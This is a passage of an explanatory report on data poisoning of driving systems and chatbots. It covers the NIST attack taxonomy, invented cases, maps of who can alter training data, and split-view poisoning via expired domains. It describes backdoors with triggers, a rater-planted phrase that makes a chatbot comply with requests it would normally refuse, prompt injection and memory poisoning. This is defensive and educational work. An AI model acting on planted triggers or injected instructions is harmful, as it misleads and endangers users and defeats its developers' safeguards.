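# Data poisoning in autonomous vehicles and chatbots: how corrupted training data changes behaviour, and how to guard against it

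## What data poisoning is and how driving systems and chatbots learn

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from. An attacker inserts false training examples, or alters genuine ones, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. In January 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a simple example in which someone slips many instances of inappropriate language, such as insults, into the records of past conversations used to train a chatbot. The chatbot learns the insults as common usage and repeats them to customers. The attacker can do this without breaking into the chatbot, and while the training software works as its engineers intended.

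The same news release mentions autonomous vehicles, which developers might train on images of highways and streets with road signs. Someone able to alter those images could influence how the car behaves, much as whoever wrote the insults could influence the chatbot, though the consequences could be worse.

The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed that a computer worm could spoil the automatic production of signatures, the byte patterns firewalls use to recognise worms, by sending out decoy traffic. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made an email filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages, though each of those messages contained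 something like a whole dictionary.

### How training turns examples into behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". Training sets the parameters. The training program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the answer stored in that example, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST report that sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, describes this as optimising the model to minimise a specific loss function. Engineers choose the loss and the structure of the model, but the rules for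 recognising a stop sign come from the examples.

With *n* examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with a stored answer $y_i$, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for the input $x_i$, and $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the stored answer. Because the formula contains no term for who supplied an answer or whether it is true, whoever writes the examples shapes the model's behaviour. A photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" counts for $1/n$ of the average, the same as a correctly labelled one.

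Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's training data holds 1,000 replies to customers whose parcels are late, and an attacker has turned 50 of them into insults. A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, and the usual training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A model that fitted this data perfectly, and drew its replies according to its probabilities, would therefore insult about one such customer in twenty. Real models do not fit their data so exactly, and what they learn in one situation affects their replies in similar ones. The actual fraction would therefore probably differ, but insults would still become more common.

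Plenty of honest data dilutes an attack of this sort, but much less so when the attacker picks a situation that the honest data do not cover. If all 50 insults follow the name of a product that appears in no genuine record, the model has only poisoned examples of that situation to learn from, and it can fit them without getting worse at anything else. Behaviour that appears only in the presence of a planted cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger.

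Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of stored answers. The model acts, a scoring procedure returns a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the reward. An attacker can corrupt whatever produces the reward, such as human ratings. Driving systems and chatbots both use reinforcement learning and training on stored answers, usually one after the other.

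### The learned parts of a driving system

For more than two decades, developers built self-driving cars mostly as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the steps that follow sensing: the car works out its position on a map, perception detects and classifies the objects around it, prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Any of these modules may contain machine learning, and training examples differ between modules.

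A training example for perception is a street image in which a person or a program has marked and labelled each sign, vehicle and pedestrian. An attacker can therefore corrupt the image, the labels, or both. Prediction needs less labelling because a recording of traffic already contains the answers. The model receives the first few seconds of the recording, and the correct answer is what the other cars did next.

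A driving system can learn to plan by imitation. The inputs are recorded scenes and the answers are the human driver's steering and acceleration, so the model learns the driver's bad habits too. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe two difficulties with plain imitation. First, the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the car is going, which researchers addressed by giving the model a command such as "turn left" along with the image. Second, once the car strays a little from what the human drivers did, it meets situations that are rare in the recordings, where it makes larger errors and may leave its route or collide with something. If an attacker planted a few driving clips, those rare situations are presumably also where there would be the fewest honest clips to counteract them.

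Another design, called end-to-end, replaces the chain with one network that runs from camera to steering. ALVINN, an early neural network, mapped road images to steering commands, and its modern successor PilotNet learned from human demonstrations to steer a car on real roads. Nebot and Berrio Perez use Tesla's Full Self-Driving software as their main commercial example. According to them, version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network, which Tesla trained on driving from its customers' cars, using the moments when a driver took over as a training signal. They say such systems usually learn to drive competently by imitation, then use reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations, some from the fleet and some from simulation.

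Guan and colleagues point out that many current systems called "end-to-end" still build internal descriptions of the scene, such as an overhead view or a list of objects. They count as end-to-end because all their parts are trained together to produce the final driving plan. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, takes this intermediate approach. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned system in which one component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects a pure end-to-end design that goes straight from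 pixels to steering, because engineers can hardly see how it reaches a decision.

A driving system's design affects where poisoning would show. If corrupted labels have taught a separate perception module to misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, an engineer can see the error in the module's output. In a single network, a corrupted clip could tie a scene directly to a wrong manoeuvre, with no intermediate output to inspect. Waymo checks paths against physical constraints and traffic laws, which should stop some bad manoeuvres whatever their cause. But the check needs information about which laws apply at that spot, and it would help less if that information came from the same misread sign.

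Much of the training material no longer comes directly from people either. Waymo wrote in 2025 that its cars' driverless mileage far exceeded the manually driven mileage it once relied on. Programs pick out the stretches of driving worth learning from, other programs label them, and Waymo retrains its models on the result. It also uses large "teacher" models to train the smaller ones that fit in a car. A fault planted in a labelling program or a teacher model could therefore pass into a great many examples without anyone editing each one, though none of this makes poisoning likely in itself.

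### The stages of chatbot training

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developers usually train in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text taken mostly from the internet. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next. Anyone whose web page ends up in the collection has therefore written training examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of its computing budget. According to NIST, collections of that size are far too large for people to monitor and filter successfully.

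Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not necessarily answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore fine-tune it, using the same next-token prediction on a much smaller set of example conversations that contain the kind of answers they want. These conversations are usually of high quality, and because there are fewer of them, each one counts for a larger share of the average loss than a web page did in pre-training. NIST's conversation records fit most naturally at this stage, where a company adapts a general model to its own customers.

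In the next stage, people compare alternative answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards. A dishonest rater shifts which answers the reward model scores highly, and so changes the chatbot's behaviour without writing any text for it to imitate. Vassilev and colleagues list published poisoning attacks on web text, fine-tuning and human feedback, and they note that the data for fine-tuning and human feedback may be deliberately collected from large numbers of people.

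Two things besides training also shape what a chatbot writes. The developer usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and many chatbots fetch documents or web pages while composing an answer. Both change the text the model works from but not its parameters.

### Poisoning and the things people confuse with it

An attack counts as data poisoning if the attacker altered the training data and training carried that change into the model's parameters. The altered stop sign is the most familiar source of confusion. In NIST's example, someone adds markings to a stop sign and an autonomous vehicle mistakes it for a speed limit sign. This is an evasion attack if the car was trained on clean data and the markings exploit a weakness in the finished model. In that case, removing the markings ends the problem at that junction.

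Now suppose nobody has touched the sign, but months earlier an attacker relabelled some stop-sign photographs as speed limit signs, and the car's model learned from them. The car misreads the sign in the same way, this time because of poisoning. Cleaning the sign would not help, and every car with that model has the fault.

A backdoor combines the two. Vassilev and colleagues describe the first published one, the BadNets attack of 2017, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The model learned to link the patch with that class, and afterwards misclassified any image that carried it. On the road, this would look just like evasion, because in both cases a car misreads a sign with a sticker on it. But a model trained on clean data would have no particular reason to fail on a backdoor's sticker,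 so an investigator who has such a model can test it on the same sign. A single misreading would be weak evidence, since a clean model also sometimes fails for unrelated reasons.

Prompt injection is a related attack on chatbots. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a document can take effect as if the developer had written it. If a customer asks the chatbot to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to insult the reader, the chatbot may insult the customer, much as in the poisoning case. But the model's parameters have not changed, and other customers' conversations are unaffected.

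Many assistants now also keep notes from one conversation to the next, and attackers can target these notes. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a false fact planted in an assistant's memory may resurface weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. In the running example, the assistant stores a note that a certain customer enjoys being insulted. Memory poisoning persists, as data poisoning does, but it corrupts a stored note and leaves the model itself unchanged, so deleting the note removes the corruption. Kasabji adds that, so far, mainly security researchers have demonstrated the technique.

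These boundaries hold only while the text stays out of training. If a developer later trains on its chatbot's conversations, an insult that entered through a web page becomes a training example like any other. When a system keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft's Tay chatbot did in 2016, they can poison it with little more than conversation.

Honest error is harder to separate from poisoning, because it also corrupts the training data. A tired annotator might label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or a company might forget to remove real conversations in which its staff lost their tempers. Vassilev and colleagues leave such non-adversarial flaws out of their classification. There is some reason to treat them differently, because scattered mistakes push a model in many directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker's examples all push it the same way.

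A system's record with accidental noise is a poor guide to how it will withstand an attacker, as Perdisci and colleagues showed in 2006. The developers of Polygraph, a program that generated worm signatures, had reported that it could cope with at least 80% irrelevant traffic in its data. Perdisci and colleagues had the worm send a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shared some byte patterns with that copy but lacked the ones that every working copy needs. Polygraph tended to group each worm with its own decoy and extract the wrong pattern. About 50% of this deliberate noise was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures. Polygraph looked for shared strings of bytes, so we can infer little from these percentages about how much noise a neural network can tolerate.

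Honest errors can also be systematic. If a labelling program misreads every snow-covered stop sign, the car will learn the mistake just as it would if someone had mislabelled the signs deliberately. Somebody who finds a few hundred stop signs labelled as speed limits usually cannot tell from the images alone whether the cause was error or sabotage. They also need to know who made the labels and whether the mistakes would benefit anyone.

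## Identifying the type of attack with the NIST classification

Someone who suspects sabotage needs to work out what kind it is, because a check that catches one kind may miss another. Ordinary testing will usually show that a model has become worse at everything, but it can easily miss a backdoor. In their NIST report (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), Vassilev and colleagues give each kind of attack a name and an identifier. They separate systems that predict from systems that generate, and within each group they sort attacks by four criteria that an investigator can also use: the stage of learning at which the attack happens, its goal, what the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows.

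### Four questions about an attack

Poisoning happens in the training stage. Evasion, prompt injection and most attacks on privacy happen in the deployment stage, when the trained model is in use. If a system keeps learning, its training stage continues after release. Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning cases: the Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspected malware. In all three, the attackers supplied their examples after a first version was running, and counted on the developer to keep updating it.

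An attack on any system can have one of three goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. Poisoning attacks mostly target availability or integrity, but researchers have also poisoned training data to make it easier to infer something about the rest of the data, such as the fraction of records with a certain sensitive attribute.

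An attacker of a predictive system may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the training program, or the inputs to the finished model. They may also be able to send the model queries and read its answers. Vassilev and colleagues add a sixth "capability", the label limit, which is actually a restriction, since the attacker can alter examples but cannot choose their labels. Control is probably the most useful of the four questions in practice, because access records can help to answer it, whereas the attacker's goal often has to be guessed.

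The last question is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the structure of the model and the settings used to train it. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may at most be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

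Attackers who know more about a model and its training data can poison it more efficiently. A black-box attacker can mislabel examples, but may need a great many of them. An attacker who knows the data and the model can search for the examples that would do the most damage once the model is trained on them. A grey-box attacker can run that search on a substitute model and hope the examples it finds also work on the real one. A leaked copy of a training set can therefore help an attacker even if nobody can change the original. The attacker's knowledge doesn't change the identifier of a poisoning attack, though, because only evasion has a separate black-box entry.

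### The classes of poisoning

**Availability poisoning** makes a model worse on nearly all inputs. The attacker needs to control training data, often a lot of it. The attack causes a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy, so a developer who tests the model before release will usually notice.

The term "availability attack" can be misleading. The 2024 edition, also by Vassilev and colleagues, defined it as an indiscriminate attempt to break down a model's performance, while the 2025 definition concerns other people's access to the system. A poisoned perception module that mistakes half of all pedestrians for signposts still responds promptly, but the attack belongs in this category because nobody can rely on the module's answers. The 2025 chapter on poisoning also keeps the older sense of the term.

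**Targeted poisoning** changes the output on a few inputs chosen by the attacker, such as the stop sign at one junction. It also requires control of training data. An attacker who controls the labels too can simply add several mislabelled examples that resemble the target. Overall accuracy may hardly change, so a tester would have to try the affected sign, or a very similar one, to see the fault.

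In a broader version, called subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets every input that shares certain features, such as all cyclists at dusk. The attack needs few poisoned examples, but the number grows in proportion to the size of the group. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as targeted poisoning, but don't say how large the group can get before the attack counts as availability poisoning.

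**Backdoor poisoning** plants a behaviour that a trigger switches on. The difference from targeted poisoning is easier to see in symbols. Let $f$ be the poisoned model, $x$ an ordinary input, and $x \oplus t$ the same input with the trigger $t$ added. In targeted poisoning, $f(x^*)$ is wrong for a few chosen inputs $x^*$. In a successful backdoor attack, $f(x)$ stays correct for nearly all ordinary inputs, while

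$$f(x \oplus t) = y_{\text{attacker}}$$

for nearly every $x$, where $y_{\text{attacker}}$ is the output the attacker wants. Tests on ordinary data only ever measure $f(x)$, so the damage stays out of sight until somebody presents the trigger.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. The model can learn to link the trigger to the attacker's output only if some training examples contain the trigger. After training, the car or chatbot behaves normally unless the trigger appears in an input. The attacker therefore has to act twice, perhaps months apart, first by altering the dataset and then by presenting the trigger on the road or in a conversation.

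This requirement is looser than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone who controls the source code can plant a backdoor, particularly where a developer outsources training to another company. An attacker can also plant one by changing the model's parameters directly. The attacker does not have to deliver the trigger personally either. If the trigger is a word that customers often type, they will supply it, though the attacker then cannot choose when the behaviour appears. A common trigger is also more likely to expose the attack. According to the NIST glossary, an effective Trojan, a term that overlaps heavily with backdoor, needs a rare trigger because frequent misbehaviour would make users suspicious.

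**Clean-label poisoning** is poisoning in which the attacker does not control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software decides how to label it. The same would apply if a self-driving car developer received an outsider's photographs and had its own staff label them. The term describes the attacker's method rather than their goal, so a clean-label attack can also be an availability, targeted or backdoor attack, and it causes the same kind of damage as that type. The poisoned data is different, though, because a reviewer who checks whether the labels match the images may find nothing wrong. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors.

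In **model poisoning**, the attacker alters the model's parameters, or the updates to them, directly rather than through the training data. Most published attacks are on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send false changes to cause a targeted fault, insert a backdoor or spoil the model for everyone, though the last usually requires a large percentage of the devices. A tester who sees only the model's behaviour will therefore have trouble telling model poisoning from data poisoning.

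Model poisoning can also occur when a supplier delivers a model that is already faulty. Vassilev and colleagues include in this category an attack in which someone manipulates the random numbers used during training so that the model performs worse on certain classes. This attacker changes neither the data nor, directly, the parameters, so "model poisoning" is a rather loose description.

The identifiers for these classes differ between the two halves of the scheme:

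| Class | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | NISTAML.013 | NISTAML.013 |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | NISTAML.024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | NISTAML.023 |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012, or NISTAML.021 for a clean-label backdoor | no entry |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 (availability), NISTAML.026 (integrity), NISTAML.051 (supply chain) | NISTAML.051 |

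In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev explains that the index of identifiers allows precise references to attacks and should help industry build products that check compliance. The index has some flaws, though. It lists NISTAML.013, officially named "Data Poisoning", only under availability for predictive systems, but under both availability and integrity for generative systems, so the number alone doesn't identify the goal of an attack on a chatbot. NISTAML.037 appears in the index as "Training Data Attacks", a kind of privacy compromise, but in the body of the report the same number marks a general passage on training-time attacks, including poisoning. Supply chain attacks have a top-level heading alongside the goals, although a supply chain is a route that an attacker could use for any goal. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a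 notice of an error on the first page of the index, which a future update will correct. An incident record should therefore probably give the name of the class and the goal next to the number.

### Predictive and generative systems

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. A predictive model assigns an input to a category or estimates a number. Most driving perception is predictive, since it involves identifying whether an object is a pedestrian and estimating how far away it is. Generative models, which include chatbots, produce new content.

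The generative half of the NIST classification has a different list of things an attacker might control. It keeps training data, the model and queries, drops the label limit, source code and test inputs, and adds resource control, which covers documents and web pages that the system reads while working. A backdoor in a chatbot therefore needs control of training data and a way to deliver the trigger, such as a query or a web page that the chatbot will read.

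The generative index has no numbered entry for clean-label poisoning. This makes some sense for pre-training, which uses no separate labels, but less for fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a model on real support conversations, a malicious customer can write the question while an honest employee writes the reply, which is very close to clean-label poisoning.

A driving system built on a language model, such as Waymo's Gemini-trained component for interpreting unusual scenes, falls between the predictive and generative halves of the classification. Such a model is trained as a generative system but used for prediction. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that generative models can do predictive jobs, such as judging the sentiment of a text, but do not say which half should then apply. They also discuss models that combine images and text, but mainly how altered inputs affect them after training.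 They call testing these models against poisoning an open challenge.

It is reasonable to apply both halves of the classification to these systems. The generative half is better for tracing how an attacker could have got in, because it covers web text, human feedback and models bought from outside. The predictive half is better for describing what goes wrong on the road. Some cases would still be ambiguous. If a car misbehaves because its model has read words on a roadside poster, the attack could be evasion (NISTAML.022) or indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). Neither is poisoning, since nobody tampered with the training.

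### From the 2024 edition to the 2025 one

Many articles still describe the NIST scheme by the four headings of the first edition, so it helps to know how they relate to the current one. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the two editions to 4 January 2024 and 24 March 2025, although the first has "e2023" in its number. The 2024 edition by Vassilev and colleagues named four main types of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, the last for generative systems only. These headings mix methods with targets, since evasion and poisoning are ways of attacking and privacy is something to attack. Within them, the first edition already used the same dimensions as the current one: stage, goal, control and knowledge.

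"Abuse" is the heading most likely to cause confusion. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Identifies Main Types of Adversarial Machine Learning Threats* summarised it as the malicious insertion of incorrect information, which sounds like poisoning. But the 2024 edition places abuse violations under indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants material for an already trained system to read. The 2025 edition drops that section, though it still lists "abuse" as a keyword. Vassilev and colleagues now treat the use of a chatbot to spread misleading information as an integrity violation. Misuse enablement differs from the old abuse category because it covers attempts to defeat an owner's restrictions.

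Suppose an attacker puts false claims about a medicine on a web page. Someone using the 2024 categories might classify this as abuse. Under the 2025 scheme, it is data poisoning if a developer trains a model on the page, indirect prompt injection if a chatbot reads the page while answering a question, and both if both happen.

No newer edition seems to have appeared by October 2026. NIST (2026) still listed E2025 in slides for a January 2026 workshop, and the OECD's catalogue of AI policies lists the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues in an entry updated in May 2026. NIST intends to revise the report as attacks and defences develop, so anyone quoting an identifier should check the edition first.

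### Six cases

Five of the following cases are invented. The other is Tay.

**A labelling contractor assigns wrong labels, more or less at random, to a third of a developer's street images.** The attack happens during training, and the contractor controls the labels but needs no knowledge of the model. If the aim is to ruin the perception module, this is availability poisoning of a predictive system (NISTAML.013). If the contractor had only relabelled pedestrians as signposts, the module might still have done well on everything else, and the attack would be better described as an integrity violation. If the contractor was careless and meant no harm, the classification does not cover the case.

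An attacker fixes an unusual marker beside pedestrian crossings where a developer's cars record human drivers. The drivers brake at the crossings, and the developer trains a planning model to imitate them. Later the attacker puts the same marker on an open road, hoping a car running the model will brake for it. This is an attempted clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) because the recorded braking, which serves as the label, is correct, and the attacker controls part of the scene both in the training data and later on the road. The attacker never has access to the developer's computers. The attack might well fail, because the crossing already explains the braking and the model may learn nothing about the marker.

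**A fleet of cars trains a shared model by federated learning, and an attacker who controls some of the cars sends false updates so that the model stops detecting one make of van.** The attacker aims to compromise the model's integrity and controls model updates, so this is model poisoning (NISTAML.026). Each car presumably needs a copy of the current model to train it, so the attacker knows the parameters but not the other cars' data, which makes this a grey-box attack. If the attacker instead fed doctored recordings to those cars and let them compute their updates normally, it would be data poisoning, even though the server might receive much the same updates.

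**Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot changed its behaviour by talking to it.** Tay kept learning after its release, so its users' messages were training data. The users needed no inside knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues record it as the first real-world poisoning attack, and the attack fits NISTAML.013. Its goal is less clear. Making a chatbot say what its users want is an integrity violation. But Microsoft took Tay down after less than 24 hours, which ended everyone's access. That would count as an availability breakdown if the users had intended it. Classifying an attack by its goal requires some evidence of intent beyond the outcome itself.

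**An attacker adds conversations to a chatbot's fine-tuning data in which every request to summarise a text about a certain company gets a garbled answer.** This attack fits two classes. It resembles a backdoor (NISTAML.023) because the company's name works as a trigger, and targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) because it affects only a narrow set of requests on a chosen subject. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack of almost exactly this form, in which a "trigger word or phrase" leads to bad summaries, and refer the reader to targeted poisoning. The two classes are easier to tell apart for images, where a trigger such as a patch in the corner is clearly separate from the object pictured, than for text, where the trigger may be the subject itself.

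One way to decide whether a company's name is the target or a trigger is to consider the attacker's aim. The name is the target if the attacker wants to damage what people can learn about the company, and a trigger if the attacker chose it only as a signal to use later. If nobody can tell, it seems best to record both NIST identifiers.

A paid rater prefers harmful answers whenever the request contains a certain nonsense phrase. The company trains its reward model on these ratings, and afterwards anyone who types the phrase can get the chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The rater controls training data, while whoever uses the phrase only needs to be able to send queries. This is a backdoor, NISTAML.023, with misuse as its goal. However, the NIST report's index lists backdoor poisoning of generative systems only under integrity and privacy, and lists only prompt injection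 under misuse. The report's diagram of attacks on generative systems does connect backdoor poisoning with misuse. Someone who looked under misuse in the index would therefore not find this attack, even though Vassilev and colleagues describe it in their text.

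## Finding who can change the training data

The six cases depended largely on what the attacker controlled, such as the labels, the scene in front of a camera, or the updates from a few cars. A developer can learn much of this before an attack by mapping where its training data comes from and who can change it before training. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of real vulnerabilities suggesting that the map should cover software, networks and storage as well as the suppliers of data and models.

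### Mapping a pipeline

It is easiest to start with the training run, because its settings list the files it read. Each file came from a storage system, a program or a supplier, which got it from somewhere else. Whoever draws the map follows every branch back to a person, a sensor or a public website, and records who can add examples, alter them or set their labels at each step. The map should also show who decides which examples to keep. An engineer who discards most of the clean photographs of snow-covered stop signs adds no false data, but leaves fewer clean examples to outweigh any poisoned ones that somebody else has added.

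When a developer's own car photographs a stop sign, several people can change the resulting training data. A passer-by can put a sticker on the sign before the car arrives. A program on the car then decides whether to upload the picture. An annotator at a contractor draws a box round the sign and names it, a second person checks a sample of the annotator's work, and the finished file goes into storage. The passer-by can change only the picture. The annotator can change the label but probably not the picture. An administrator of the storage system can change both, even after the check. The map therefore needs to show when each person can make changes, as well as who they are, because a review can only catch changes made before it.

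The map should also record whether a dataset consists of files or only of links. Only someone with access to the storage can change the files. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the owner of any listed website can change what the next person downloads from it.

### Entry points in a driving system

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the weak points of a car's vision system into three attack surfaces: the data, the model, and the inputs to the finished system. Poisoning enters through the data or through a model that someone else trained. The table below gives typical arrangements, but each developer's will differ.

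| Entry point | Who can add examples | Who can alter them | Who sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet cameras and uploads | Drivers of the cars, and anyone who can place an object beside the road | Staff who run the upload and storage systems, or an intruder in either | The human driver, when a model learns by imitation |
| Public datasets | The maintainers, and outside contributors if they accept any | The maintainers, sites that host copies, and owners of linked websites | The maintainers or their annotators |
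| Purchased datasets | The supplier and its subcontractors | The supplier, and whoever handles delivery | The supplier's annotators |
| Labelling contractors | Usually nobody | Annotators, if their tools let them edit images | Annotators and reviewers |
| Automatic labelling | Whoever sets the rules for picking recordings | Engineers who maintain the program | Whoever trains or updates the labelling model |
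| Simulators | Scenario writers and suppliers of digital objects | Engineers with access to the code | The simulator, which knows what it has drawn |
| Pre-trained components | The supplier, and everyone who could reach the supplier's data | The supplier, and the site that hosts the file | The supplier |

These entry points differ in how many people can use them and how much influence each person has. Thousands of drivers may contribute recordings, but one driver's recordings are a tiny part of the total. If the developer selects moments when a driver took over from the software, as Tesla reportedly does, someone who repeatedly takes over at the same junction might get more clips into training than their mileage would suggest. Whether those clips would change the software's behaviour depends on how the developer chooses among them.

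Few people can change automatic labelling programs and "teacher" models, but each of them could affect more examples than any annotator. A calibration file, which tells the software how the camera and lidar line up, might also belong on the map. Gupta and Passerone describe a processing step that filters, synchronises, calibrates and combines the sensor readings before the perception model receives them. An error in that step could shift the position of every object in a recording, even if nobody changed an image or a label.

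For bought-in data and labelling, the developer needs to list the accounts that can save a label as well as the company's name, because a contractor may pass work to subcontractors. Pre-trained components are harder to trace, because the developer also needs the supplier's record of who could change its training data. If a car's vision-language model began with pictures and captions from the web, everyone who could alter those web pages had some access to the car's training. Further training by the developer does not necessarily remove what they planted, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived a later user's fine-tuning.

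### Entry points in a chatbot

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides development into preparing data, pre-training, post-training (which includes fine-tuning), and evaluation and improvement after release. Different people can access the data at each stage.

| Entry point | Who can add examples | Who can alter them | Who sets the answers or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
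| Web crawls | Anyone who publishes a page that the crawler visits | Site owners, editors of open sites, and buyers of lapsed domain names | Whoever wrote the page, since the next words serve as the answer |
| User conversations | Any user whose settings allow training | Staff and contractors who select and clean the records | The chatbot, or an editor who rewrites its replies |
| Ratings | Users and paid raters | Staff who run the rating system | The same users and raters |
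| Contractor-written examples | The contractor's writers | Reviewers and editors | The writers, who often supply both question and answer |
| Public fine-tuning sets | The publisher and its contributors | The publisher, and anyone who gets into its account | The contributors |
| Text written by other models | Whoever runs the other model or writes its prompts | Staff who filter the output | The other model, and so indirectly whoever shaped its training |

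Almost anyone can plant a page for a web crawl to collect, but the enormous amount of other text dilutes its effect. Far fewer people write examples for a contractor, but each of them can supply a complete false question and answer at a stage of training where each example has more influence. Text from another model poses the same problem as a pre-trained component, because the developer inherits a pipeline it did not build. The developer may also collect such text unknowingly if people publish chatbot answers on pages that are later crawled.

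Whether user conversations are an entry point depends on the provider and the account. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Users can keep new conversations out of training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls. OpenAI also excludes temporary chats for as long as they remain temporary. By default, it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu or from the API, through which other companies build on its models, though organisations that use the API can choose to share data.

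Anthropic applies a similar setting to its chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?*, the setting covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions from those accounts, but not commercial products, which have separate terms. If a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using their new and stored chats in future training runs, but the chats stay in models it has already trained or begun to train. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records that Anthropic used to train only with a user's permission and now trains unless the user objects. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025, and Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training. A planted conversation could therefore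 enter a training run years after it was written, though an investigator would also have years to find it.

The evidence for Google's Gemini is less direct. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, a news article written when Anthropic announced its change, reported that Google also had training turned on by default and let users opt out. Google may have changed the setting since, so its current policy is the one to check.

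These settings protect the privacy of people who don't want to contribute, but someone who wants to poison a chatbot will leave training on. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its internal trust and safety models, so a user who has turned training off might still supply examples to those models. The policies establish only that a member of the public can submit text that the provider may use for training, not that conversations go into training unread and unfiltered.

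### Expired domains and timed edits

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can add examples to the dataset and examines the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could add them at all. Their attacker has little skill or money, no inside help, and no knowledge of the dataset beyond what its maintainer has published.

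Their first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M is a set of about 400 million captioned pictures, but its maintainers published only the captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures separately. By then some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired name and serve different pictures from the old addresses, so users may train on pictures the maintainers never indexed. The captions stay the same, which makes this a form of clean-label poisoning.

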